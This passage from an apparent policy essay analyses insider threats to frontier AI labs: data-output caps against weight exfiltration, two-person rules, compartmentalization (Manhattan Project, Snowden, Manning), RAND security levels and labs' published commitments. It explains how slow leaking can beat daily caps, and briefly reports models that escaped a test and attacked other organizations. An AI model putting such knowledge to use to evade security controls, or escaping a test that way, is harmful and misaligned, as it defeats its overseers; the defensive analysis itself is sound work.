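cap < effective size ÷ useful life

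If the lab replaces a model and deletes it after a year, the cap has to be below 100 gigabytes divided by 365 days, or about 270 megabytes a day. That is 37 times stricter than the original 10 gigabytes. If the model stays useful for five years, the cap has to be below about 55 megabytes a day.

Some models will stay useful for longer than that, especially any that could help someone make a weapon. Labs may also keep their old models, as Anthropic has promised to do with its public ones. No practical daily cap is low enough to stop an insider who has decades to leak the weights.

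A cumulative count deals with this better. The lab adds up everything that has left an enclave since the model arrived and stops all output at a fixed total until somebody has investigated. With a limit of 10 gigabytes, an insider taking 10 gigabytes a day would reach it on the first day, and one taking 50 megabytes a day would reach it after 200 days. As long as the count never resets, both would be stopped with a tenth of what they needed.

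Legitimate work also uses up the allowance. Plain text takes about four bytes per token, so RAND's SL4 cap on a 1-terabyte model would allow about 34 million tokens a day, or 68,000 answers of 500 tokens each. That is enough for a research group but far too few for a popular chatbot. This may be why rate limits caused what RAND describes as a heated debate. Some of its experts thought the limits were incredibly useful for preventing theft and would barely affect normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would do normal work a lot of harm. Both groups could be right if they had different systems in mind.

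Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on how much data can leave each enclave, one that would hold even if nobody detected an attempt to leak the weights. They have not settled on a number, and they warn that the method works only when the model is much larger than the outputs people need. They suggest reducing the outputs, for example by deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or by sending out a plan for an experiment and letting a less capable model carry it out.

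### Two people who believe the same thing

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part in a sensitive action, such as copying the weights. Its strength depends on how likely it is that both are disloyal. If one person in 1,000 would leak, and people decide independently, both members would leak in one pair out of a million (0.001 × 0.001). The rule therefore looks very safe, since one in 1,000 is twice the highest rate estimated earlier for a lab over five years.

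Colleagues are not independent, though. They read the same news, talk to one another, and may have joined the lab for the same reasons. If p is the chance that one person would leak and ρ is the correlation between two colleagues' intentions, the chance that both would is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If p is 0.001 and the correlation ρ is 0.1, the chance that both members of a pair would leak is about 0.0001, or one pair in 10,000. This makes the rule 100 times weaker than it would be with no correlation, because if one member would leak, the chance that the other would rises from 0.1 percent to about 10 percent.

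The effect is larger if any two people in a group can act together. The table compares a single pair with the 20 people who could make copies under RAND's SL3 benchmark. The figures for the correlated group come from a beta-binomial model, a standard way to describe people whose choices are linked.

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both members of a given pair would leak | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
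| At least one of 20 people would leak | 1 in 50 | 1 in 92 |
| At least two of the 20 would leak | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 220 |

Requiring two people instead of one reduces the danger by a factor of about 100 if they are independent, but by a factor of only 2.4 with the correlation. The correlation also reduces the benefit of adding a third person. The chance that three given people would all leak is one in a billion if they are independent, and about one in 54,000 with the correlation.

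Nobody has measured this correlation at an AI lab, and 0.1 is only an illustration. Colleagues who share an opinion may not share a willingness to steal, but the American spies who worked with partners and the Cambridge group in Britain show that willingness to betray an employer can spread through friendship and marriage.

The last row of the table is also a worst case, because it assumes that two willing people find each other. Someone looking for an accomplice has to reveal what they want. Even with the correlation, nine out of ten colleagues they might ask would be loyal, and any of those nine could report them. A cautious insider may decide not to ask anyone, so the rule probably deters more people than the arithmetic suggests.

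A lab can keep much of this benefit by choosing the second person itself. An approver assigned at random from another team is less likely to share the requester's grievance than a friend the requester picks. The US government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on recommends rotating these duties to reduce collusion, and they add that at least one of the two people must be a custodian with the highest level of vetting. RAND goes further at SL4, where even two people acting together should need someone else's approval to reach the machines that hold the weights.

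Loyal approvers also have to pay attention. A person who approves 50 routine requests a week will probably approve the next one without much thought. Requiring approval works best for rare actions, and copying a complete set of weights should be rare.

### Snowden and the administrators

Edward Snowden is the best-known example of someone who used technical access to leak secrets out of belief. He worked for contractors at an NSA site in Hawaii, mostly as a systems administrator, and thought the public should know how much of its communication the agency was collecting. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that he began downloading documents in bulk in July 2012, about ten months before he flew to Hong Kong, and took around 1.5 million of them. Snowden disputes that number.

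Most NSA staff could see only what their own work required, but administrators had to maintain the systems that stored everyone else's secrets. Officials told NPR in 2013 that Snowden's duties included moving sensitive documents to safer places on the agency's internal network, so copying them looked like part of his job. Reuters reported that the Hawaii site had not yet installed the agency's newest software for detecting leaks.

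The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule that summer to stop administrators from entering server rooms or transferring data to removable drives alone. In August he said the agency also planned to cut its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90 percent, mainly by automating their work. These measures addressed what Snowden had done, and a strict two-person rule would probably have made it much harder.

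The NSA had trouble putting its reforms into practice. The Defense Department's inspector general audited some of the reforms in 2016, and *The New York Times* obtained a censored copy of the audit through a lawsuit the next year. The agency had not consistently locked its server racks. It had not meaningfully reduced the number of people with special privileges or the power to transfer data, and could not document how many there had been before the leaks. In 2018, five years after Alexander's announcement, the NSA's own inspector general reported that the agency was still not applying two-person controls properly at data centres and equipment rooms.

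No public record shows how often the rule has stopped anyone, and such a record would not include the people it deterred. The rule didn't end the removal of secrets. Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, had taken material home for about 20 years when the FBI arrested him in 2016, and prosecutors put the total at up to 50 terabytes. He seems to have been hoarding rather than acting out of belief, and much of what he took predated the rule.

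A lab has an easier task than the NSA because it can apply the rule to a few files that hardly anyone needs to copy, whereas the NSA had to protect millions of documents that thousands of people needed to read. But a lab also has administrators, and restricting researchers does little good if an infrastructure engineer can change the restrictions. RAND therefore treats changes to the code that protects the weights as seriously as access to the weights. At SL3, two people have to approve each change and nobody can bypass them. At SL4, others must also have at least 24 hours to object.

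### What the labs promise, and whom they leave out

Anthropic has published the most detail about its protections. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard and said it had more than 100 security controls. Two people have to authorize access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software. Anthropic had also introduced early limits on outbound data, which it hoped to tighten until nobody could remove a model without being noticed. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows that the network enforces these limits, whereas SL4 requires the hardware to enforce them.

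Anthropic's policies have changed most on insiders. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, promised that under its ASL-3 standard attackers without state backing would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states could do so only at significant expense. The October 2024 version listed employees among the attackers the standard should stop, but excluded states that specifically targeted the company, including by compromising an insider. In May 2025, about a week before the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", which it defined broadly as people who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

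That group could include a large share of the technical staff at a company that trains models. It certainly includes the people best placed to leak a model, so the ASL-3 standard does not promise protection from them. The two-person rule and the outbound limits still apply to them and may well stop some, but Anthropic doesn't claim that these controls are enough.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic still called sophisticated insiders "out of scope" and said that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It added that no other frontier developer met that bar either (quoted in a *Financial Times* story relayed by Faisal, 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). This is unusually candid, and it gives outsiders a much clearer idea of the risk than a general promise of strong security would.

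OpenAI described its controls in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* in 2024. Several people have to approve access to storage that holds model weights, and the permission expires unless someone renews it. The research systems can connect only to approved places on the internet. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, also requires extra safeguards during development for models that reach, or seem likely to reach, its "Critical" level of capability, even if OpenAI never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* objects that the details are vague or missing, and that some risky internal models may fall below that level or never be tested for it.

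Google DeepMind ties its Frontier Safety Framework to RAND's levels. The September 2025 version recommends SL2 for models that could give substantial help to someone making biological or chemical weapons, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. Because SL2 doesn't cover insiders, a lab could follow the framework fully and still have no particular defence against an employee who wanted to leak a model with dangerous knowledge of biology. Google may do more in practice, since it has long experience of defending itself against states.

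| Company | Published measures | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two-person authorization, approved software only, outbound limits on the network | Excludes those who can get access to systems that process weights |
| OpenAI | Approval by several people, access that expires, restricted internet connections | The published commitments give little detail |
| Google DeepMind | RAND levels that rise with a model's capabilities | Outside the threat model at SL2, included from SL3 |

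Outsiders doubt that the leading companies have fully reached even SL3. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. According to Faisal, Anthropic replied that RAND had done the reviews without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the precise rating, but if a company falls slightly short of SL3, the defences it lacks may be the ones against insiders.

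All of these commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic's changes show how easily a company can revise one shortly before having to meet it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concluded that standards set by law would give the most protection against states but also impose the heaviest costs, while self-regulation would cost companies the least and produce uneven security. A lab that restricts its researchers when its competitors don't is the only one whose work slows, and a common rule would remove that disadvantage.

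### What the limits cost

Limits on access to the weights most hinder researchers who study what goes on inside a model. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and interpretability gives full access to the weights, so it fails all three SL3 options. Limits on output also affect these researchers far more than people who only need the model's answers. Suppose a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 numbers in each layer for every token, at two bytes per number. A complete record for one token takes 2 megabytes, about 500,000 times the size of the token itself. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, which would cover complete records for 500 tokens, or less than a page of text.

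Interpretability researchers would therefore have to do their analysis inside the protected system and take out only the results. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding in Weight Enclaves, so a researcher there couldn't write a few lines, look at the result and try again, as most do now. Each new piece of code would need testing and a signature first. Researchers could still experiment quickly outside the enclave with less sensitive models, but some questions arise only with the most capable model. Some of these researchers are looking for signs that a model is deceptive or dangerous, so delaying their work also creates a safety risk.

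The limits may be hardest to reconcile with training across several sites. Data centres that train one model together have to keep exchanging updates, and without compression a full set of updates is about as large as the model. Under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a single exchange for a 1-terabyte model would take 100 days, as long as it would take to steal the model. Thiergart and colleagues keep each enclave in one building and allow no direct network link between enclaves, so staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. They speculate that some kinds of training could work with one such delivery a day, but admit that the rule may make distributed training infeasible. The rule would be very expensive for a company that has already spread its computers over several states.

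Limits on access generally slow work. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends isolating systems and restricting what employees can reach, but Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that such measures could slow the development of new models. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would most damage productivity, collaboration and culture. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies survey their staff before tightening controls and design the new rules around how people work. This seems sensible, since people who find a rule unworkable will press for exceptions.

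Emergencies create the strongest pressure for exceptions. If a model starts behaving dangerously or a service fails at night, engineers want to act at once, and waiting for a second approval or a 24-hour review could prolong the damage. The government guidance on two-person controls tells organizations to consider this risk. At SL5, RAND puts security first, even if that means engineers can't connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix a critical fault. A lab can reduce the delay by allowing one person to shut a system down while still requiring two to copy or move the weights. It also needs enough custodians to keep two on duty at all hours. That takes at least nine people working 40-hour weeks, nearly half of the 20 whom RAND would allow to make copies.

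## What does dividing up information gain and cost?

Locking the weights on a few guarded servers does little to protect what researchers know about how a model works. Organizations usually protect that kind of secret through compartmentalization, dividing information so that each person sees only what they need for their work. The US Army used it on a huge scale in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Two physicists there, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, still gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design because of their beliefs.

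### Groves's rules and Oppenheimer's exception

General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. At its peak it employed nearly 130,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, Groves had two basic rules. People could have classified information only if their job required it, and only as much as the job required. Employees worked in small teams that were not allowed to discuss or inspect one another's work. The Army split up factory blueprints and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers, so that nobody could easily work out what the materials were for.

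Groves also restricted what the laboratories could share with each other. Under a 1943 agreement, Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange only information that would help both, and only through named people. The agreement ruled out several subjects, including production reactors and the timing of the work.

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, had looser rules inside its fence. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, let people read any document that would help them work better or keep secrets more easily. He did not regulate conversation, and the laboratory held a weekly colloquium on its technical problems. Oppenheimer insisted that such exchanges were essential for solving difficult problems, according to the Nuclear Museum, and told Groves they were good for morale. Groves thought the scientists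 were discussing too much of the wider project, so they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians to the colloquium. In return for this freedom, the scientists accepted fences, censored mail and limits on travel.

Oppenheimer's reasoning seemed sound in 1944, when the laboratory discovered that the plutonium it would receive would not work in the simple bomb it had planned. That August he reorganized the staff around implosion, a much harder design that uses explosives to compress the metal. Theorists, explosives experts and metallurgists had to work out the design together, and they tested a bomb 11 months later.

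### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs, a German pastor's son, joined the Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain after the Nazis took power. In 1941 the physicist Rudolf Peierls hired him for Britain's atomic bomb project. MI5 had a 1934 German report identifying Fuchs as a Communist, but physicists were scarce, and officials cleared him. Soon after starting work, he offered his help to Soviet intelligence on his own initiative, through a German Communist in London. He later said that he trusted Soviet policy completely and believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to the death.

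In late 1943 Fuchs went to New York with a group of British scientists to work on separating uranium. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 and joined the theorists working on implosion, so his job required him to know the most important parts of the design. In February 1945 he gave his courier, an American chemist named Harry Gold, a written account of the design, and in June he gave him a fuller description with a sketch. In September he added figures on how fast the United States was producing uranium and plutonium for bombs, although Groves had forbidden discussion of production schedules at Los Alamos.

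Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 to run theoretical physics at the Harwell atomic research laboratory, and passed on more secrets from 1947 until early 1949. He had spied for about eight years, with one long break, and had taken almost no money. By the end he was having doubts about Soviet policy. He told MI5 that he had kept two compartments in his mind, one for his friendships and one for his spying.

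The Venona codebreakers exposed Fuchs in 1949, when they read part of a wartime Soviet cable that summarized a scientific report from New York. American officials found the original report in their files, listing him as the author. MI5 couldn't use the cable in court, so one of its interrogators talked to Fuchs over several weeks until he confessed in January 1950. He served nine years of a 14-year sentence and then moved to East Germany.

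### Theodore Hall

Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. He worked on experiments that measured how well an implosion compressed metal. In October 1944, while on leave in New York, he and a college friend, Saville Sax, looked for a way to contact Soviet intelligence. They found a journalist who worked for it, and Hall handed over a report on the laboratory and its leading scientists. He supplied more over the next ten months, including material on implosion, first through Sax and then through another American courier, Lona Cohen.

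Hall had left-wing sympathies, but he later said his main reason was fear of an American monopoly on the bomb. He was not paid. His known deliveries from Los Alamos spanned less than a year, though he may have had further contact with Soviet intelligence in the late 1940s.

A Soviet cable from November 1944 gave Hall's real name, and American codebreakers had read it by 1950. The FBI questioned Hall and Sax in 1951. Both denied everything, and the bureau had no evidence it could use in court. Hall became a respected biophysicist in Cambridge, England. The public learned of the cables in the 1990s, and he died in 1999 without facing charges.

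The Department of Energy notes that neither Fuchs nor Hall knew the other was spying. Hall's material added to Fuchs's and confirmed it, which was valuable because Soviet officials worried that the Americans might be feeding them false information. Dividing up secrets offers less protection when a foreign service has two sources who can fill each other's gaps.

### Would tighter compartments have stopped them?

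A third spy at Los Alamos, David Greenglass, had a narrower job and passed on much less of value than the two physicists. He was an Army sergeant who worked as a machinist, making parts for the implosion experiments. As a technician, he could not attend the colloquium, and he supplied rough sketches of the parts he had seen. But the difference was partly due to his having little scientific training, so the comparison overstates what the rules achieved.

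Tighter compartments might have limited Hall's knowledge to his own measurements, although a talented physicist could have inferred a good deal from those. They would have restricted Fuchs less, because he was one of the people calculating how the bomb would work. Only a rule against moving between compartments would have restricted him much, since he could then have known about uranium separation or the bomb's design, but not both. That rule would also have deprived Los Alamos of a theorist it badly wanted.

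Soviet intelligence also obtained information from laboratories at Berkeley and Chicago, despite their stricter rules. Investigators caught several of the spies there during the war, partly by watching Soviet officials and American Communists, but learned nothing about the Los Alamos cases until it had ended.

The most famous estimate of how much compartmentalization delayed the atomic bomb comes from Leo Szilard, a physicist who helped persuade the US government to study the bomb. He told a Senate committee in December 1945 that keeping scientists apart had delayed it by 18 months, because nobody could "put '2 and 2' together" and see that the United States could produce enough light uranium for a weapon (Leviero, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*). British scientists, who could talk to one another more freely, had worked this out and told the Americans in 1941.

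Szilard's account is weak evidence against Groves, because it describes a failure in 1940 and 1941, before the Army ran the project. Civilian research officials had already introduced compartments by then, but they were also slow for other reasons. The chairman of the American uranium committee received the British findings in 1941 and locked them in his safe without showing the other members. That was excessive secrecy, but it was one man's decision. Szilard's figure of 18 months is a guess about how history would have gone otherwise, and nobody can check it.

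Other scientists complained about the Army's own rules. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month and compared the policy to working with "three hands tied behind your back". But the laboratory's current head of classification, quoted in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *80 years of nuclear secrets* (2023), attributes the project's success to its culture of guarding information. Both could be right about different jobs. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) points out that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many parts of the project. A factory worker reading a dial lost little by not knowing what it measured, but a theorist stuck on a problem could lose months.

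Historians usually estimate that the spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building its bomb. Even if stricter rules at Los Alamos had prevented this gain, they could easily have delayed the American bomb by several months while Groves was trying to end the war. He put speed first even in security decisions. He cleared Oppenheimer, whom he considered essential, despite Oppenheimer's past associations with Communists.

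### From "need to know" to "need to share", and back

The US government later decided that it had divided its secrets too much. By early 2000 the CIA knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future September 11 hijacker, had a US visa, and it soon learned that another future hijacker had flown to Los Angeles. The agency did not have the two men added to the government's watch list until August 2001. FBI officials also withheld information about Mihdhar from the bureau's own agents investigating an earlier al-Qaeda attack, partly because the officials misunderstood the rules separating intelligence from criminal cases.

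The 9/11 Commission argued in 2004 against limiting information to people with a "need to know", because officials can't tell in advance who will need it. It recommended a culture of "need to share" instead. Agencies opened up many of their databases, and the State Department put a large collection of diplomatic cables on a military network that hundreds of thousands of people could use.

Chelsea Manning was one of them. She was 22 and worked at a base near Baghdad, where her job concerned Iraqi militias. Over about four months in 2010, she sent WikiLeaks some 250,000 diplomatic cables and nearly 500,000 military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. One of the first cables concerned a banking dispute in Iceland. She later told a court she had wanted to start a public debate about American military and foreign policy. She was caught because she confided in a hacker she had met online, and he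 informed the authorities. Manning received a 35-year sentence, which President Obama commuted after she had served nearly seven years.

After WikiLeaks began publishing the cables in bulk that November, the State Department cut the network's access to them, and the Pentagon restricted copying onto discs and drives. In October 2011 Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up insider-threat programmes. Snowden began downloading NSA documents in bulk about nine months later.

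Supporters of sharing and supporters of secrecy each cite a disaster, but the two had different causes. The FBI agents could not get information they needed about a particular suspect, while Manning could read vast numbers of documents unrelated to her job. An agency could address both problems by letting people find out that a document exists and ask for it, while giving them immediate access only to documents on their own subject. The agency would need staff to answer the requests quickly, and someone who works on a sensitive subject could still leak everything about it.

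### RAND's steps for AI companies

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an imaginary lab to explain how an AI company could divide up knowledge of its methods. One team has a training recipe that lets the lab reach a given level of performance with much less computing power than its competitors need. Dr. Chen works on another team, which chooses training data, and she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

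| Security level for methods | How the lab divides information | What Dr. Chen receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary login security, no compartments | The full recipe |
| 2 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | A summary, after her manager asks the other team's leader |
| 3 | Named compartments with lists of authorized people, enforced and monitored by software | A summary that leaves out the techniques, sent through a recorded channel |
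| 4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, and software that tracks copied material | The same kind of summary, after two people approve it, marked so that a leaked copy can be traced to her |
| 5 | Separate secure buildings, and staff who belong to only one of the top compartments | The same kind of summary, checked by a security officer and physically carried to her building |

Moving from level 1 to level 2 probably brings the most improvement for the least effort. It requires no new technology, and an insider on Dr. Chen's team could no longer simply open the recipe. Level 3 adds a record of who asks for what, which could expose someone who keeps collecting material from other teams. At level 4, even an administrator with full control of one compartment's computers can't read another compartment's files. At level 5, Dr. Chen does not know who works on the recipe, and anyone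 who moves between the top compartments may first have to wait out a cooling-off period.

The people who wrote the recipe still know it after all these steps, so an insider on that team could describe it to a friend, just as Fuchs could describe the bomb. The summaries also work only if someone on the recipe team understands what Dr. Chen needs. If that person leaves out a detail that seems minor but would have changed her decision, neither team may ever find out, which was Szilard's complaint.

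Suppose a lab with 1,000 staff divides its secrets equally among five compartments of 200 people. One insider can then take a fifth of the secrets instead of all of them. If n insiders join compartments at random, the average share they can take between them is:

1 − (1 − 1/5)^n

Two insiders could take 36 percent and three could take 49 percent. But only about a fifth of all pairs of colleagues could still discuss their secret work freely. Most pairs in a large company never need to, so the amount of disruption depends on where the lab draws the boundaries. A boundary between two groups that rarely work together would disrupt little, while one through the middle of a joint project could ruin the project.

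The calculation also assumes that people don't change compartments. An employee who works in a different compartment each year has seen three-fifths of the secrets after three years, and a cooling-off period doesn't make them forget. A lab that wants to stop a patient insider has to limit how many compartments a person enters over their whole career there, as well as how many they can enter at one time. Researchers who want to change projects would dislike that.

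The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted strongly agreed that protecting methods requires fairly sophisticated compartments, and largely agreed on the basic measures at levels 1 and 2. As with the controls on weights, they disagreed about the measures most likely to slow work. Neither side generally denied that strong security was needed or that it was expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified the costs for a particular organization. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the constraints to become noticeable at level 3. They consider the level 5 measure of confining people to one compartment especially difficult in AI, because researchers often combine ideas from several areas.

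### Does secrecy slow research?

No published study seems to have measured how dividing up information affects output inside an AI lab. Economists have studied restrictions on sharing information between organizations, where they can compare similar work done with and without access to earlier results.

Heidi Williams studied human genes that the company Celera had sequenced first and kept behind restrictive licences for up to two years, until a public project published the same sequences. In a 2013 paper, she found that the restrictions had reduced later research and product development on those genes by roughly 20 to 30 percent. Daniel Gross examined about 11,000 patent applications that the US government kept secret during the Second World War. The secrecy was fairly effective at hiding the inventions, but it also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on them.

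Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied scientists whom the First World War cut off from foreign research. After the cutoff, those who had relied most on foreign work published less in leading journals than those who had relied on work from their own country. The effect was larger for those who had relied on the very best papers.

These studies strongly suggest that secrecy has drawbacks, but their figures do not apply directly to a lab. Dr. Chen gets a summary, whereas a researcher shut out of Celera's data had nobody inside the company to ask. But teams within a lab usually depend on each other's work much more than separate organizations do, so a badly placed boundary could do more harm.

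An experiment by Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani is closer to the situation inside a lab. They ran a programming contest on a computational biology problem. Some competitors could see and reuse one another's solutions during the contest, and others could not. Sharing helped competitors improve the best existing approach efficiently but also led them to explore fewer approaches. A lab might therefore lose less than expected by separating teams early, when it wants several independent attempts, and lose more later, when it needs to combine them.

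### A weight file can't be divided up in the same way

Compartments are useful for protecting methods because each team can do its work knowing only part of what the lab knows. They are also useful for protecting details of the lab's defences. The engineers who maintain the outbound limits don't need to know which employees the security team is investigating, and few people need to know exactly what triggers an alert. If an insider learns about only one defence, a foreign partner still has to guess about the others.

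A trained model, by contrast, has to exist somewhere as a complete set of weights to run. Even if a lab divided its researchers into 50 compartments, the administrators of the system holding the weights could still reach the full set. The lab therefore has to guard the weights where it stores them, with the enclaves and two-person rules already described. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that anyone with the weights may be able to infer some of the methods used to create them, so a stolen model can partly undo years of separation between teams.

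AI assistants create another way around the boundaries. A coding assistant that can search all the company's files may answer an employee's question with material from a project they aren't allowed to see. It can also find in seconds what would once have taken a curious insider weeks to find, so a lab has to limit each assistant to the access its user has.

### OpenAI's shared code

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from November, draws on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of its research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. Some employees had been warning leaders about security since before ChatGPT's launch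 in 2022, and several concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

The repository's size and complexity may once have offered some protection, but AI agents can now search it. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

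OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither the weights nor other critical details of its models. If so, the shared repository puts the company's methods and plans at risk much more than its models. OpenAI also says it has restricted access to sensitive work, though outsiders can't tell how much a typical researcher can still read.

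Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, explains that a shared repository makes work across projects easier but doesn't isolate the projects as separate repositories would. She describes how researchers from the security company Hacktron got from a flaw in OpenAI's public forum to its internal repository in less than 72 hours. They proposed one harmless change and stopped without reading the code. An outsider who takes over an employee's account can see whatever that employee can see, so compartments limit the damage from hackers as well as from insiders.

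In August, a senior OpenAI executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a companywide effort in which more than 250 people looked for flaws across more than 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Fixing flaws makes it harder for an outsider to get in, but it does not reduce what an authorized engineer is allowed to read. To do that, OpenAI would have to decide which colleagues should stop seeing each other's work, which is likely to meet more resistance than a software update.

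Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. Moving a quarter of the production engineers sacrifices a lot of speed, so he may have been too pessimistic, but the move came only after years of internal warnings.

### Staff can't object to a project they can't see

Compartments can also hide dangers from the people best able to recognize them. During the war, workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant did not know enough about the material they were handling to store it safely. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos and realized that they might accidentally start a nuclear chain reaction. Oppenheimer sent Richard Feynman to explain the danger. Feynman recalled that the Army at first did not want the workers to know how the material behaved. Once the workers understood the danger, they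 redesigned parts of the plant.

Secrecy also limited who could object to using the bomb, because most of the people working on the project had never heard of it. In July 1945 Szilard and dozens of colleagues in Chicago signed a petition urging President Truman not to use it on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender on published terms. Groves delayed the petition, and it never reached Truman. According to the Nuclear Museum, compartmentalization also helped divert it, though that was not the policy's purpose.

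In 2018, someone with moral objections told the news website The Intercept about Dragonfly, a Google project to build a censored search engine for China. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees had reportedly known about it, and the secrecy had prevented an internal argument for more than a year. The leak started that argument, and about 1,400 employees signed a letter saying they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their own work. Google later ended the project. A lab that hides controversial work from its staff may give some of them a reason to leak.

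People who work on AI safety have particular reasons to look at work across projects. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees told executives the company was not securing its models well enough, months before those models escaped a test and attacked other organizations. The executives replied that they had to test quickly to release the models on time. The warnings didn't work, but employees whose access was limited to other projects could not have given them.

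Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, make a broader case for openness in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They call the freedom to work closely with outside experts "an essential safety mechanism". OpenAI says they violated its rules for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Whoever is right about the dismissals, strict compartments would make the kind of work the letter describes very difficult. At level 4, the RAND framework includes reviews of what staff publish, and at level 5 it keeps the most valuable methods inside approved buildings.

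A lab could give a small safety team access to every compartment. In the example with 1,000 staff and five compartments, a team of ten would raise the average share of secrets that a randomly chosen insider could take from 20 percent to 20.8 percent. This average understates the danger because a foreign intelligence service would try to recruit one of the ten. The team would therefore need the strictest vetting and close monitoring. It would also need an exception to RAND's level 5, which allows nobody to work in more than one of the top compartments.

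## Do fair treatment and lawful ways to object reduce the risk?

People sometimes leak because they are convinced that something is wrong and see no other way to act on it. A trusted way to object might stop some of them, especially at a company that treats its staff fairly. It should also make the lab a better place to work, while most of the controls described so far make it less pleasant. But it can work only on people who would accept something less than a leak.

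### Whom would a lawful channel divert?

Supporters of lawful channels for objecting usually cite Edward Snowden. He says he raised his concerns about surveillance with more than ten officials before he leaked. The NSA said it could find only one relevant email, in which he asked a question about legal authority. Snowden has also said that the treatment of Thomas Drake influenced him. Drake, an NSA executive, had taken similar complaints to his superiors, the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional investigators, and later talked to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, but the case collapsed and he pleaded guilty only to a misdemeanour. If Drake's treatment did influence Snowden, a channel that employees distrust may be no better at preventing leaks than having none.

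Chelsea Manning's case is less clear. She told the hacker who later reported her that she had gone to an officer with evidence that Iraqi police were detaining people for criticizing the government, and that he didn't want to hear it. But by the dates she later gave in court, she had sent WikiLeaks the war reports a few weeks before that, so the rebuff can't have started the leaking, though it may have hardened her views.

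Since 1971, the US State Department has had a formal Dissent Channel that lets diplomats send objections to senior officials and forbids reprisals. Even so, in 2016 somebody gave *The New York Times* a Dissent Channel memo in which 51 diplomats criticized American policy in Syria. But leaking an argument does much less damage than leaking a collection of secret cables.

A lawful channel offers little to someone loyal to another state. Montes wanted Cuba to have American secrets, which a complaints office could not have provided. A channel might have helped before Cuba recruited her, but she objected to US foreign policy, which her employer at the time, the Justice Department, didn't set. Few of the recent disclosures in Herbig's data were to the American public, and a hotline seems unlikely to divert people who leak to foreign governments. A channel might divert a larger share of people at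 an AI lab, where more staff have strong views about the work itself.

A formal channel for objections lets employees be heard, but it doesn't oblige the company to agree. An employee who reports a hidden test result may be satisfied when the company publishes it, but one who thinks everyone should have the weights will probably be refused, and must then decide whether to accept that, resign or leak. Wilder notes that most people who leak to the public receive no material reward, so a pay rise is unlikely to change that decision.

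### Carnegie Mellon's evidence

The main research on fair treatment as a defence against insiders comes from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) studied "perceived organizational support", how far employees believe their employer values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly.

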